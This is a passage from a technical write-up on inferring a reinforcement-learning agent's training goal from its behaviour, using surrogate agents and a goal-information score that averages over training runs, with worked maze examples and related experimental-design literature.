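The number $\alpha$ is the *temperature*. At a low temperature, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value, and at a high temperature it chooses almost at random.

Two runs will usually arrive at somewhat different action values, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the largest difference between them over all actions in state $s$. Hussing and colleagues prove that, for any positive $\kappa$, if both runs use the same temperature and

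$$\alpha(s) \ge \frac{\Delta(s)}{\kappa}, \quad \text{then} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_2) \le 2\kappa .$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ over the actions the first policy takes. It is zero when the policies are identical.

The proof splits the logarithm into two parts. For any one action in state $s$,

$$\ln \pi_1 - \ln \pi_2 = \frac{Q_1 - Q_2}{\alpha} + \big(\ln Z_2 - \ln Z_1\big),$$

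where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the sums that make each policy's probabilities add up to one. The first part is at most $\Delta(s)/\alpha(s)$, which is at most $\kappa$. Each term in $Z_2$ is at most $e^\kappa$ times the matching term in $Z_1$, so the second part is also at most $\kappa$.

For example, suppose two line surrogates are in the test maze. One estimates a return of 10 for heading to the line and 8 for heading to the gem, and the other reverses these values. The largest difference is 2, so the theorem gives the following bounds.

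| Temperature | $\kappa$ | First surrogate picks line | Second surrogate picks line | Divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 98% | 2% | 3.86 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 0.12 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 52% | 48% | 0.005 | 0.2 |

The surrogates still prefer different objects at every temperature. They behave alike in the last row because both choose almost at random, and random choices give a test almost no information about the goal.

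QED is meant to avoid this by lowering the temperature as the runs come to agree. Hussing and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of training, the disagreement shrinks with every update, so the temperature can fall and both policies end up close to optimal. But the proof assumes that each update covers every state. A real agent gets no experience of a maze it never enters, so its action values there need not converge.

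In practice, a run has no access to another run's action values. QED instead trains two sets of action values within each run and raises the temperature where they disagree. Early disagreement within runs explained 77% of the variance in disagreement between runs across the tasks tested, so it is a reasonable stand-in. QED also caps the temperature, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

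The cap is meant to keep training stable, since a high temperature can ruin it. In a toy problem with two equally good actions, Hussing and colleagues gave the agent data about only one of them. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent learned that action. At 0.15, it tried a wider range of actions, relied on wrong value estimates for those it had no data on, and drifted away from both good actions.

QED was tested on 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged cheetah run, with ten seeds per task and two underlying algorithms. It reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100, and with a well-chosen setting the agents' returns didn't fall. The strongest settings lowered one algorithm's return by about 5% and the other's by more than 10%. Learning also took longer, and the divergence often stayed above 1 on tasks with many joints to control.

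The policies' actions also moved closer together, so added randomness doesn't fully explain the agreement. With ordinary training, one cheetah began with a small hop, another with a walk, and a third with a medium hop followed by a larger jump. With QED, all three began with a wide jump.

The main limitation for a tester is that Hussing and colleagues averaged the divergence over states that the trained policies visit, because they wanted to know whether runs behave alike in normal use. They point out that policies can agree in those states and vary widely in others. The taxi networks, for example, behaved identically with five jobs and very differently with seven. A tester who uses QED therefore still has to measure the spread between surrogates in the test maze.

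Other work aims to make separate training runs return identical policies. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an algorithm as replicable if two runs do this with high probability, even though each gathers its own experience. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that one algorithm is replicable when the runs share their internal random numbers and break ties by a fixed rule. The target's training run didn't share those random numbers, so a tester would learn no more about the target from a hundred identical surrogates than from one.

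### Predicting preferences from the training sequence

Some differences between agents come from parts of their training that a tester may know about, such as earlier stages. Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients to predict an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals.

Each of the 298 agents trained on a different sequence of one or two stages, some of which also included an irrelevant object. Every agent was then tested on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The agents' preferences were fairly orderly. A single score per object for each agent predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

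The method represents an agent by ten numbers, which is also the total number of colors and shapes in the tests. A matrix converts these numbers into a value for each feature (a color or a shape), and an object's value is the sum of its two features' values. The matrix captures how readily the network learns each feature and how learning one affects the others. The probability that the agent reaches an object first is proportional to the exponential of the object's value, and reaching neither counts as an option with value zero.

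To make a prediction, the method simulates training on the ten numbers alone, adjusting them step by step so that the simulated agent reaches the stage's goal more often. The next stage starts from wherever the last one ended. For stages with no irrelevant object, Brown and Young derive the result directly. Training on goal $g$ brings its value $V(g)$ to a fixed level $c$, and changes the value of any other object $o$ by

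$$\big(c - V(g)\big)\,\frac{K(o,g)}{K(g,g)},$$

where $V(g)$ is the value before the stage and $K$ measures how similar two objects are to the network.

With Brown and Young's fitted parameters, $c$ is 1.43 and the value of a red cross starts at −1.38, so training on red crosses raises it by 2.82. The similarity ratio is 0.63 for a blue cross and 0.25 for a red ring, so the blue cross's value rises from −1.19 to 0.57 and the red ring's from −2.03 to −1.34. Given a choice between them, the agent should reach the blue cross first in 58% of mazes, the red ring first in 9%, and neither in 33%.

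The formula also explains why early goals can interfere with later ones. If the agent then trains on blue crosses, their value has to rise by only 0.86, compared with 2.62 in an untrained agent, so this agent learns roughly a third as much about blue in the second stage.

Brown and Young tested the method by holding out a quarter of the training sequences at a time. The average divergence between predicted and observed choices was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for guessing that all three outcomes are equally likely. When they fitted the method to one-stage agents only and used it to predict two-stage agents, the divergence was 0.185. A version that considered only the last stage did much worse, at 0.264. A version that ignored the order of the stages came close to the full method, with 0.155 on the held-out sequences and 0.202 on the two-stage agents. Most of the predictable variation therefore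 came from which goals an agent had trained on rather than their order.

Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, so they didn't measure the spread between runs separately. They argue that having many similar training sequences serves a similar purpose. But when a prediction is wrong, either the method or the seed could be the cause.

Their results put a rough limit on the seed's effect. Fitting feature values directly to each agent's observed choices gave a divergence of 0.125, compared with 0.151 for latent policy gradients on the same data. Unlike latent policy gradients, the direct fit can capture a seed that makes an agent value some feature more than usual. Such effects therefore add at most about 0.027 to the divergence on average, though they could add much more in a particular test.

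The method also gives only one prediction per training sequence, so it can't represent a sequence whose runs split between the line and the gem. Retraining a few sequences with ten seeds each would show whether this happens.

Once fitted, the method can predict the effect of a new training sequence with very little computation. But fitting it took hundreds of agents, and Brown and Young used only one architecture and objects with simple, separate features. Nobody knows whether it would work for goals that don't break down into features so neatly.

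### The target is still one draw from ordinary training

Making the surrogates behave alike does not change the target agent. If ordinary training on the line reward produces several kinds of agent, the target could be any of them, including a kind that no longer appears among the surrogates.

Suppose 30% of agents from ordinary line training reach the gem first in 80% of mazes, and the other 70% of agents do so in 20% of mazes. All agents trained on the yellow reward reach the gem first in 80% of mazes. The tester uses a method that makes every line surrogate behave like the larger group, then runs a line-trained target in ten mazes.

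If the target is one of the 30%, it has an 88% chance of reaching the gem first at least seven times. The tester would then conclude, with odds of at least 256 to 1, that its training reward was yellow. The tester would make this mistake with about 26% of all line-trained targets. With surrogates from ordinary training, the same results would give odds of only about 3 to 1. Training more of the narrowed surrogates wouldn't reveal the mistake, and running the target in more mazes would make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion.

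The language-model runs from Mendi and Bent show how this could happen. Their three runs on the accuracy reward had an average dependence gap of 0.029, and the three with the bonus averaged 0.084. Suppose a tester had one surrogate for each reward, with a gap equal to that reward's average, and was trying to identify which reward the third accuracy run was trained on. That run's gap was 0.110, so the bonus surrogate would be the closer match and the tester would name the wrong reward. One of the bonus runs also had a gap of 0.110.

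Narrowing is easier to justify when testing what the target pursues, since training in mixed mazes is a good way to get surrogates that seek lines. The starting odds should still come from ordinary runs. QED is less useful here because it makes surrogates agree, but not necessarily on the right goal, so they might all go for the gem.

Latent policy gradients narrow the prediction using information about the target's own training, so the narrowing applies to the target too. This works only if the tester knows the target's training sequence, and the prediction must still include the differences between runs of that sequence.

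A tester can check for overconfidence by training a few extra agents in the ordinary way on known rewards and using them as practice targets. If the odds from the narrowed surrogates favor the wrong reward by 256 to 1 in a quarter of these cases, the tester shouldn't trust such odds for the real target.

A developer who hasn't trained the target yet could use QED for the target too. The target and the surrogates would then come from the same, narrower population, so the spread among the surrogates in the test maze would be a fair estimate of the uncertainty about the target.

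## Scoring a single test

A tester who has several surrogates for each candidate goal still has to choose a situation in which to test the target agent. A good score for a test counts differences between goals, but not differences between training runs with the same goal. Goal information does this as long as the tester averages each goal's predictions over its runs before calculating any entropies.

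### Averaging over runs

Let $G$ be the target agent's goal, $S$ the training run it resembles, and $Y$ the outcome of a test $x$. Each surrogate represents one run $s$ with one goal $g$. Running the surrogate on $x$ many times shows how often it produces each outcome $y$, which gives $p(y \mid g, s, x)$.

The tester doesn't know which run the target resembles, so the prediction for an agent with goal $g$ is an average over that goal's runs:

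$$p(y \mid g, x) = \sum_s p(s \mid g)\, p(y \mid g, s, x).$$

The weight $p(s \mid g)$ is the probability that an agent with goal $g$ resembles run $s$. If the tester has ten surrogates from independent runs, each gets a weight of 1/10.

Leaving $x$ out of the notation, the formula for goal information given earlier becomes

$$I(G;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G).$$

A tester who knew the goal still wouldn't know which training run the agent came from, so $H(Y \mid G)$ includes uncertainty from differences between runs as well as from action noise.

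If the tester knew both the goal and the run, only the action noise would remain, which is $H(Y \mid G, S)$. A test's information about the goal and the run together is therefore $H(Y) - H(Y \mid G, S)$. Subtracting $H(Y \mid G)$ and adding it back splits this into two parts:

$$I(G,S;Y) = \underbrace{H(Y) - H(Y \mid G)}_{\text{goal information } I(G;Y)} + \underbrace{H(Y \mid G) - H(Y \mid G,S)}_{\text{run information } I(S;Y \mid G)} .$$

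This is the chain rule for information. Neither part can be negative. It follows that

$$H(Y) = \text{goal information} + \text{run information} + \text{action noise},$$

so an outcome can be hard to predict for three different reasons, and only one of them makes the test useful for finding the goal.

The calculation for one test goes as follows.

1. Choose a starting probability for each goal, and a weight for each surrogate within its goal.
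2. Run every surrogate on the test many times and record how often each outcome occurs.
3. For each goal, take the weighted average of its surrogates' outcome frequencies.
4. Average the results of step 3 over the goals, using the starting probabilities.
5. Calculate the entropy of the distribution from step 4. This is $H(Y)$.
6. Calculate the entropy of each goal's distribution from step 3, and average these over the goals. This is $H(Y \mid G)$.
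7. Subtract step 6 from step 5 to get the goal information.

You can also get the run information by calculating the entropy of each surrogate's own frequencies from step 2, averaging these entropies within each goal and then over the goals, and subtracting the final average from the value in step 6.

### Four tests

Suppose the candidate goals are reaching lines and reaching yellow things, and they start out equally likely. The tester has ten surrogates for each goal. In every test, the agent comes to a fork and turns left or right. The numbers are invented.

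| Test | Line surrogates | Yellow surrogates | Goal information (bits) | Run information (bits) | Action noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 10 go left | 5 of 10 go left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 of 10 go left | 1 of 10 goes left | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 go left | 6 of 10 go left | 0.236 | 0.485 | 0 |
| 4 | Each goes left 70% or 80% of the time | Each goes left 30% or 40% of the time | 0.120 | 0.009 | 0.864 |

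In Tests 1 to 3, each surrogate turns the same way every time, so there is no action noise. In Test 4, every surrogate chooses at random. Half of the line surrogates go left 70% of the time and the other half 80%, for an average of 75%. Half of the yellow surrogates go left 30% of the time and the other half 40%, for an average of 35%.

In Test 2, averaged over runs, agents that seek lines go left 90% of the time and agents that seek yellow go left 10% of the time. Left and right are equally likely overall, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so $H(Y \mid G)$ is 0.469 bits and the goal information is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. If the target goes left, the probability that it seeks lines rises from 50% to 90%.

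In Test 1, the surrogates disagree as much as possible, but all of the disagreement is within groups. The target's turn would show which half of the runs it resembles, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about its goal.

Tests 3 and 4 both have a gap of 40 percentage points between the two goals, but Test 3 provides about twice as much goal information because every line surrogate goes left in that test. A left turn in Test 3 raises the probability of lines only to 62.5%, but a right turn, which happens 20% of the time, rules lines out if the frequencies are exact. In Test 4, a left turn raises the probability of lines only to 68%, and a right turn raises the probability of yellow only to 72%.

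When a test is run once, its score depends only on the average probability of each outcome under each goal. Test 4 would give the same information about the goal if 75% of line-trained agents always went left and the rest always went right, while 35% of yellow-trained agents always went left and the rest always went right. Whether the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs or from noise in an agent's actions matters only when the tester repeats a test on the same agent.

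The best test also depends on the starting probabilities. If the tester is 99% sure that the target seeks lines, Test 3 provides 0.028 bits and Test 2 provides 0.025. It then makes sense to look for an outcome that a line-seeker would never produce. But Test 3 is only better if line-seekers never go right, which the tester can't establish from ten surrogates. If the tester adds one to every count, as a simple allowance for outcomes that haven't appeared yet, Test 2 is better again.

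### Three scores that go wrong

Three other ways of scoring tests seem reasonable but can favor tests that reveal little or nothing about the goal. The table gives their scores for the same four tests. For the score based on one surrogate per goal, the table gives the average over random choices of the two surrogates.

| Test | Goal information | One surrogate per goal | Disagreement in the pooled group | Runs as extra goals |
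|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 0.40 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.13 | 0.993 | 0.129 |

With one surrogate per goal, Tests 1 to 3 always appear to be worth either 1 bit or nothing, like the worthless maze described earlier. On average, Test 1 scores higher than Test 3. Test 2 has an 18% chance of looking worthless and a 1% chance that both surrogates are exceptional, which would make the tester interpret the target's turn backwards. Using one surrogate per goal works much better on Test 4, where the score is always between 0.07 and 0.19 bits, because surrogates with the same goal behave almost alike there. But the tester needs more than one surrogate per goal to find out that they behave alike.

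Another approach is to pool all twenty surrogates and choose the test on which they disagree most, as measured by $H(Y)$. This uses no goal labels, so it can't distinguish Test 1 from Test 2. In both, ten surrogates go left and ten go right. Test 4 also scores almost as high, although 87% of the uncertainty there is action noise.

A tester might instead treat each surrogate as a separate hypothesis with probability 1/20, and choose the test that gives the most information about which one is right. This score is $I(G,S;Y)$, the sum of goal information and run information. Subtracting the action noise correctly puts Test 4 last, but Tests 1 and 2 still tie. Test 1 would look like progress because it eliminates ten of the twenty hypotheses, but the other ten are five line surrogates and five yellow ones, which leaves the two goals equally likely.

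### Nuisance parameters

Statisticians call an unknown quantity a *nuisance parameter* if it affects the outcome of an experiment but isn't what the experimenter wants to learn. For someone testing an agent's goal, the training run is a nuisance parameter. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (Feng and Marzouk, 2019) scores an experiment by the information it provides about the parameters of interest, after averaging over the nuisance parameters. This score has the same formula as goal information.

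They illustrate it with an experimenter who wants to learn $\theta$ and doesn't care about $\eta$. Both start with a standard normal distribution. The experimenter chooses a number $d$ between 0 and 1 and makes two measurements,

$$y_1 = d\,\theta + \epsilon_1, \qquad y_2 = (1-d)\,\eta + \epsilon_2,$$

where the noise terms each have variance $\sigma^2$. Raising $d$ makes the measurement of $\theta$ clearer and the measurement of $\eta$ less clear. The information about $\theta$ alone is

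$$U_\theta(d) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is highest at $d = 1$. The information about both parameters together is

$$U_{\theta,\eta}(d) = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{\big((1-d)^2 + \sigma^2\big)\big(d^2 + \sigma^2\big)}{\sigma^4},$$

which is highest at $d = 1/2$ as long as $\sigma^2$ is below 1/8.

With $\sigma^2 = 0.04$, for example, $d = 1/2$ provides 2.86 bits in total, half of them about each parameter, while $d = 1$ provides 2.35 bits, all about $\theta$. An experimenter who maximizes total information therefore learns 0.92 fewer bits about $\theta$, the parameter they wanted to learn. When the noise variance is above 1/8, the total score has two equally good maxima, at $d = 1$ and $d = 0$. With $d = 0$, the experiment reveals nothing about $\theta$, just as Test 1 reveals nothing about the goal.

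*Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) splits the total the same way as the chain rule above. Its "expected target information gain" corresponds to goal information, and its "expected likelihood information gain" to run information. Three papers from 2026 continue to use the idea. *Bayesian adaptive design for neural recruitment curves* counts only information about the parameters of interest when choosing what to measure next. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* describes the aim as finding observations that are informative about the quantity of interest whatever the nuisance parameter is. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* extends the score to a series of experiments.

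Bartuska, Espath and Tempone (2023), in *Small-noise Approximation for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design with Nuisance Uncertainty*, stress that the experimenter has to average over the nuisance parameters in both terms of the score. A tester can easily make the mistake of doing this only for $H(Y)$, where the need is obvious, and using the average entropy of the individual surrogates as the other term. The result is $H(Y) - H(Y \mid G,S)$, which treats runs as extra goals.

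Counting outcomes works for a left or right turn, but not for an agent's whole path or a long written answer, because the same path or answer may never occur twice. *Laplace-based Strategies for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design with Nuisance Uncertainty* (Bartuska, Espath and Tempone, 2024) describes an estimator for such cases. Applied to surrogates, the tester draws a goal and a run at random and records one outcome from that surrogate. They then calculate the average probability of this outcome under $M_1$ runs with the same goal, and under $M_2$ runs with goals drawn at random. The logarithm of the first average divided by the second, averaged over many such outcomes, estimates the goal information.

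The probability of an agent's path through a maze is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the maze's response to each action. The response probabilities are the same for every policy, so they cancel in the ratio, and the tester needs only the action probabilities, which the networks output.

The estimate has a bias of about $|C_2/M_2 - C_1/M_1|$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are larger when the probability of an outcome varies more from run to run. Bartuska and colleagues calculate that halving the tolerated error takes about eight times as much computation. In their examples, each new value of the nuisance parameter only requires evaluating a model again. But a tester has to train a new surrogate for each value, so the number of surrogates will usually limit the accuracy of the score long before computation does.

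### Telling theories of memory apart

Cognitive scientists face a similar problem when they compare theories of how people think. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* that a theory often has free parameters because people may differ in their strategies or priorities, so a single theory allows many different predictions. The theory corresponds to the agent's goal, and the parameter values correspond to the training run.

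One example is how memories fade. Under a power law, the probability of recalling a word after $t$ seconds is $a(t+1)^{-b}$. Under an exponential law it is $ae^{-bt}$, and under a hyperbolic law it is $a/(1+bt)$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ vary from person to person, so each law predicts a range of forgetting curves, and the ranges overlap.

Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, chose the delays at which to test people's recall by maximizing the information about which law is right. To predict the results under a law $m$ with delays $d$, they averaged over its parameters,

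$$p(y \mid m, d) = \int p(y \mid \theta_m, d)\, p(\theta_m)\, d\theta_m ,$$

which is the average over runs with an integral in place of the sum. The method is *adaptive* because it updates the probabilities of the laws and their parameters after each stage, then chooses new delays.

Participants studied lists of six words and then read other words aloud until it was time to recall the list. The method began with delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds, where the power law predicted a much steeper decline in recall than the other two laws did. Cavagnaro and colleagues ran the experiment four times, each time with five stages and a new participant at each stage. Two of the experiments favored the power law, giving it final probabilities of 0.886 and 0.996. In the other two experiments, the power law came last, at 0.093 and 0.151, but the evidence wasn't strong enough to rule out any of the laws.

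Cavagnaro and colleagues suspect that differences between participants caused the inconsistency, and that a minority of people may even follow a different law. Their procedure used estimates of $a$ and $b$ from one participant to predict the next, so by the second stage its predictions had narrowed around the first person's results. Narrowing is reasonable across several tests of one agent, because the training run is the same, but it would be a mistake to carry the narrowed weights over to a second agent from another run.

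Averaging over runs is unnecessary if the quantity of interest completely determines behavior. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) looks for decision problems that reveal how many steps ahead someone plans. In each problem, a simulated person pays to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree, then picks a path through it. A formula converts a planning depth and a memory capacity into action probabilities, so each combination has exactly one policy.

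Dubey and colleagues either fix memory capacity at two items and infer planning depth, or infer both. This suits them because they are interested in both. A researcher interested only in planning, studying people whose memories differ, would have to average over memory capacity instead.

Their results also show a limitation of scoring tests by expected information. Among trees with two branches at each point, one with six levels had slightly higher expected information about planning depth than one with five. But the six-level tree barely separated one pair of planning depths, while the five-level tree separated every pair reasonably well. A tester with three or more candidate goals should therefore check both a test's total score and which pairs of goals it can tell apart.

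Valentin and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the information from simulated results, so their method works for any theory that can generate data. A tester could use it to score tests with complicated outcomes by generating many outcomes from each surrogate. However, the network might learn to recognize the individual surrogates instead of their goals. The tester would have to check for this on surrogates that the network had never seen, because new outcomes from surrogates used in training wouldn't reveal the problem.

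### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are right if the surrogates come from independent training runs like the target's own. Otherwise, some surrogates should count for more than others.

Shared training stages are one reason to weight surrogates unequally. Suppose that in Test 2, nine of the ten line surrogates start from one pretrained network and go left, while the tenth starts from another network and goes right. Nine of the ten yellow surrogates start from the first network and go right, while the tenth starts from the second and goes left. If the target is equally likely to resemble surrogates from either network, each network should get half the weight. The weighted average for both goals is then 50% left, and the goal information falls from 0.531 bits to zero.

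In this case, the two goals produce different behavior, but the difference is reversed between the two networks. If the surrogates are typical, a tester who knew which network the target came from could identify the goal with certainty from the target's turn.

Sorting surrogates by the goal they pursue also makes the weights unequal. Of the ten surrogates sorted earlier, A, B, C and I counted fully as line-seekers and E counted half, so within the line group the first four get a weight of 22% each and E gets 11%. If surrogates come from a deliberate search for diverse policies, the tester should weight each one by how many ordinary runs behave like it.

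Finally, the tester may know something about the target that makes some runs more likely. If the target took a long time to reach a red line when nothing else was in the maze, it probably can't see red lines well. Surrogates with the same difficulty should get more weight. Bayes' rule gives the new weights, based on how often each surrogate takes as long as the target did. If one goal produces such agents more often than another, the probabilities of the goals may change too.

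### When the weights are wrong

Even if every surrogate's behavior is measured perfectly, wrong weights give wrong predictions for the goals. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues show that a test can then move a tester's beliefs away from the truth on average, which they call *negative interference*.

In their example, an experimenter observes $y = \theta x_1 + \psi x_2$ plus noise and wants to learn $\theta$. If $\psi$ is large but the experimenter expects it to be small, they will attribute large values of $y$ to a large $\theta$. In the maze, a tester who underestimates how many line-seekers have trouble seeing red will attribute too many gem choices to a preference for yellow.

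They measure the effect by the expected change in the log probability of the true answer, which is

$$r^* = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(y) \,\|\, p(y)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(y) \,\|\, p(y \mid g^*)\big).$$

Here $q(y)$ is the true distribution of outcomes for agents with the true goal $g^*$, $p(y \mid g^*)$ is the tester's prediction for that goal, and $p(y)$ is the tester's overall prediction. If the prediction for the true goal is right, the last term is zero and the test can't do harm on average. If that prediction is further from the true distribution than the overall prediction is, $r^*$ is negative.

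In Test 2, the tester predicts that 90% of line-seekers will go left. Suppose the true figure is 60%, because the weights gave too little importance to runs that go right. For a target that seeks lines,

$$r^* = 0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} = -0.42 \text{ bits}.$$

So when the target seeks lines, a test with an apparent goal information of 0.531 bits makes the tester's beliefs worse on average, even though most line-seekers go left. This happens whenever the true share of line-seekers that go left is below about 73%.

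Sloman, Bharti and colleagues prove that under some conditions there is no limit to how harmful such a mistake can be. In Test 3, for example, if the tester concludes from ten left turns out of ten that line-seekers never go right, a single right turn reduces the probability of lines to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. If the tester instead adds one to each count, the predicted chance of a right turn is 1 in 12 for lines and 5 in 12 for yellow, so the same right turn favors yellow by only 5 to 1.

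In their early experiments on memory, Cavagnaro and colleagues expected the data to outweigh all but the most extreme starting assumptions about the parameters. *Knowing what to know* (Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell, 2024) later showed that this can take a long time. It simulated 1,600 experiments of 100 trials each, in which an experimenter tried to tell the power law from the exponential law. The simulated people came from two populations with different distributions of $a$ and $b$, and the experimenter started with either the right distribution or the other population's.

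One of these distributions treats all values of $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It implies that someone who forgets exponentially will recall a word after 20 seconds only about 2.5% of the time, compared with about 16% for someone who follows the power law, even though the distribution seems neutral. In the other population, people who forget exponentially do so slowly and recall the word about 53% of the time. If the experimenter wrongly uses the uniform distribution for them, a first success at 20 seconds multiplies the odds in favor of the power law by about six, although the exponential law is correct.

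When the experimenter had the right distribution, choosing delays adaptively identified the correct law faster than a fixed schedule did. With the wrong distribution, the evidence at first favored the wrong law. Adaptive choice made this worse because it selected the delays at which the two laws' predictions differed most, and those predictions were wrong. A goal tester who searches many tests for the one with the highest goal information runs the same risk.

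When the aim was to estimate $a$ and $b$ under a single known law, adaptive choice outperformed the fixed schedule even with the wrong starting distribution. The difference is that a law determines what a person will do only once $a$ and $b$ are specified. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell note that the problem also arises with other nuisance parameters, whenever the quantity of interest doesn't fully determine behavior. An agent's goal is such a quantity, because the agent's behavior also depends on its training run.

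This may be a reason to treat runs as extra goals after all, because a tester who learns which runs the target resembles can correct the weights. Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell tried the equivalent score, which Borth had proposed in 1975, and hoped it would balance learning about the law against learning about its parameters. In simulations with the same setup, it was not consistently better at identifying the correct law.

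Using some trials to learn the parameters first seems more promising. An earlier study of how people value delayed rewards used three quarters of each experiment to learn the parameters before comparing theories. For a target agent, this would mean starting with tests that show which training run produced it, possibly including tests like Test 1 that reveal nothing about its goal by themselves.

They also recommend simulating the whole experiment beforehand with several populations. A goal tester can do this by drawing practice targets with weights that differ from those used in the score. For example, all the practice targets could come from one architecture or one pretrained network. If the tester often infers the wrong goal from the chosen test in these trials, the tester needs better weights or a test whose score depends less on them.

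## Running several tests on one agent

One test rarely identifies an agent's goal with much confidence. In Test 2, where 9 of 10 line surrogates turn left and 9 of 10 yellow surrogates turn right, a left turn still leaves a 10% chance that the target seeks yellow. Testing the target again averages out only action noise. Any unusual habit the target has will reappear in every test that triggers it.

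### Multiply within a run, then average

Suppose the tester runs tests $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and sees outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The probability of all these outcomes for an agent with goal $g$ is

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid g) = \sum_s p(s \mid g) \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid g, s, x_t).$$

The tester multiplies the outcome probabilities within each run, then averages over runs. If the agent carries no memory from one test to the next, multiplying is correct within a run because the only randomness left is noise in the agent's actions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, similarly assume that a language-model agent's repeated attempts at a task are independent, given its chance of success at that task.

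It is easy to do these steps in the wrong order and multiply the averages:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \sum_s p(s \mid g)\, p(y_t \mid g, s, x_t).$$

This formula describes a different experiment, in which the tester trains a new agent for every test.

Suppose the target turns left three times in Test 2. Nine of the ten line surrogates always turn left, so the correct probability of three left turns is 0.9 for lines. For yellow it is 0.1, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of lines, the same as after one left turn. Multiplying the averages wrongly gives $0.9^3 = 0.729$ for lines and $0.1^3 = 0.001$ for yellow, or odds of 729 to 1. If the target is like the one yellow-seeker in ten that turned left every time, this mistake makes the tester 99.9% sure of the wrong goal, and more repeats increase that false confidence.

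### What repetition can add

The table shows the goal information from repeating Test 2 or Test 4, where line surrogates go left 70% or 80% of the time and yellow surrogates 30% or 40%.

| Repeats | Test 2 | Test 2, if the tester multiplies averages | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.862 | 0.302 |
| 7 | 0.531 | 0.986 | 0.535 |
| 10 | 0.531 | 0.997 | 0.645 |
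| No limit | 0.531 | 1 | 1 |

Test 2 yields at most 0.531 bits however many times it is run, because the first turn determines all the later ones. Each repeat of Test 4 adds information because the randomness is within each policy. One run of Test 4 yields less than a quarter as much information as Test 2, but seven runs yield slightly more than Test 2 does. A tester who can do seven runs should therefore score all seven together.

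Even unlimited repeats of a test reveal only how often the target produces each outcome in that test. In Test 4 this is enough to identify the goal, because every line surrogate goes left more often than every yellow surrogate. If one line surrogate went left 40% of the time, a target with that frequency could have either goal, and more repeats would not show which.

### How often quirks recur in other tests

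Using different tests helps only if an agent that behaves unusually in one test doesn't usually do so in the others. Evidence on this comes from supervised learning, where researchers measure errors rather than goals.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks to classify small photographs, changing only the seed. One photograph was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If these successes were unrelated, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. So on familiar kinds of images, knowing that a network misclassified one image barely helps predict which others it will misclassify.

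This changes when the test images differ from the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on a larger set of photographs and estimated how much their underlying accuracy varied between runs. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. The larger figure, which Jordan can't explain, means that a network that gets one sketch wrong is more likely to get others wrong. Tests for goals are usually unlike training, so an agent's results on them may be related in the same way.

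Similar tests make this worse. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained a language model called BERT with ten seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They split the variance in accuracy between runs into a part that would exist if answers to different questions were unrelated and a part that comes from covariance between answers:

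$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j} \operatorname{Cov}(C_i, C_j),$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. On a standard test set, the total variance was less than twice the first part. On HANS, a set that its makers generated from templates, it was more than 200 times the first part, because the model tended to get questions from the same template right or wrong together. A third set had both kinds of question. The ratio was about 1.25 for questions from real-world sources and about 125 for synthetic ones.

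Testing the target agent in a hundred mazes that each contain a red line and a yellow gem, and differ only in their walls, is like asking a hundred questions from one template. The results can show precisely what the agent does when it meets those two objects, but they may provide little more evidence about its goal than a few such mazes would.

### Choosing the next test

After each outcome, the tester should update the probability of every combination of goal and run:

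$$p(g, s \mid y_1) \propto p(g)\, p(s \mid g)\, p(y_1 \mid g, s, x_1).$$

The tester can then score the remaining tests as before, using the updated probabilities instead of the original weights. After a left turn in Test 2, only nine line surrogates and one yellow surrogate are still possible. All ten would turn left again, so a repeat of Test 2 now scores zero.

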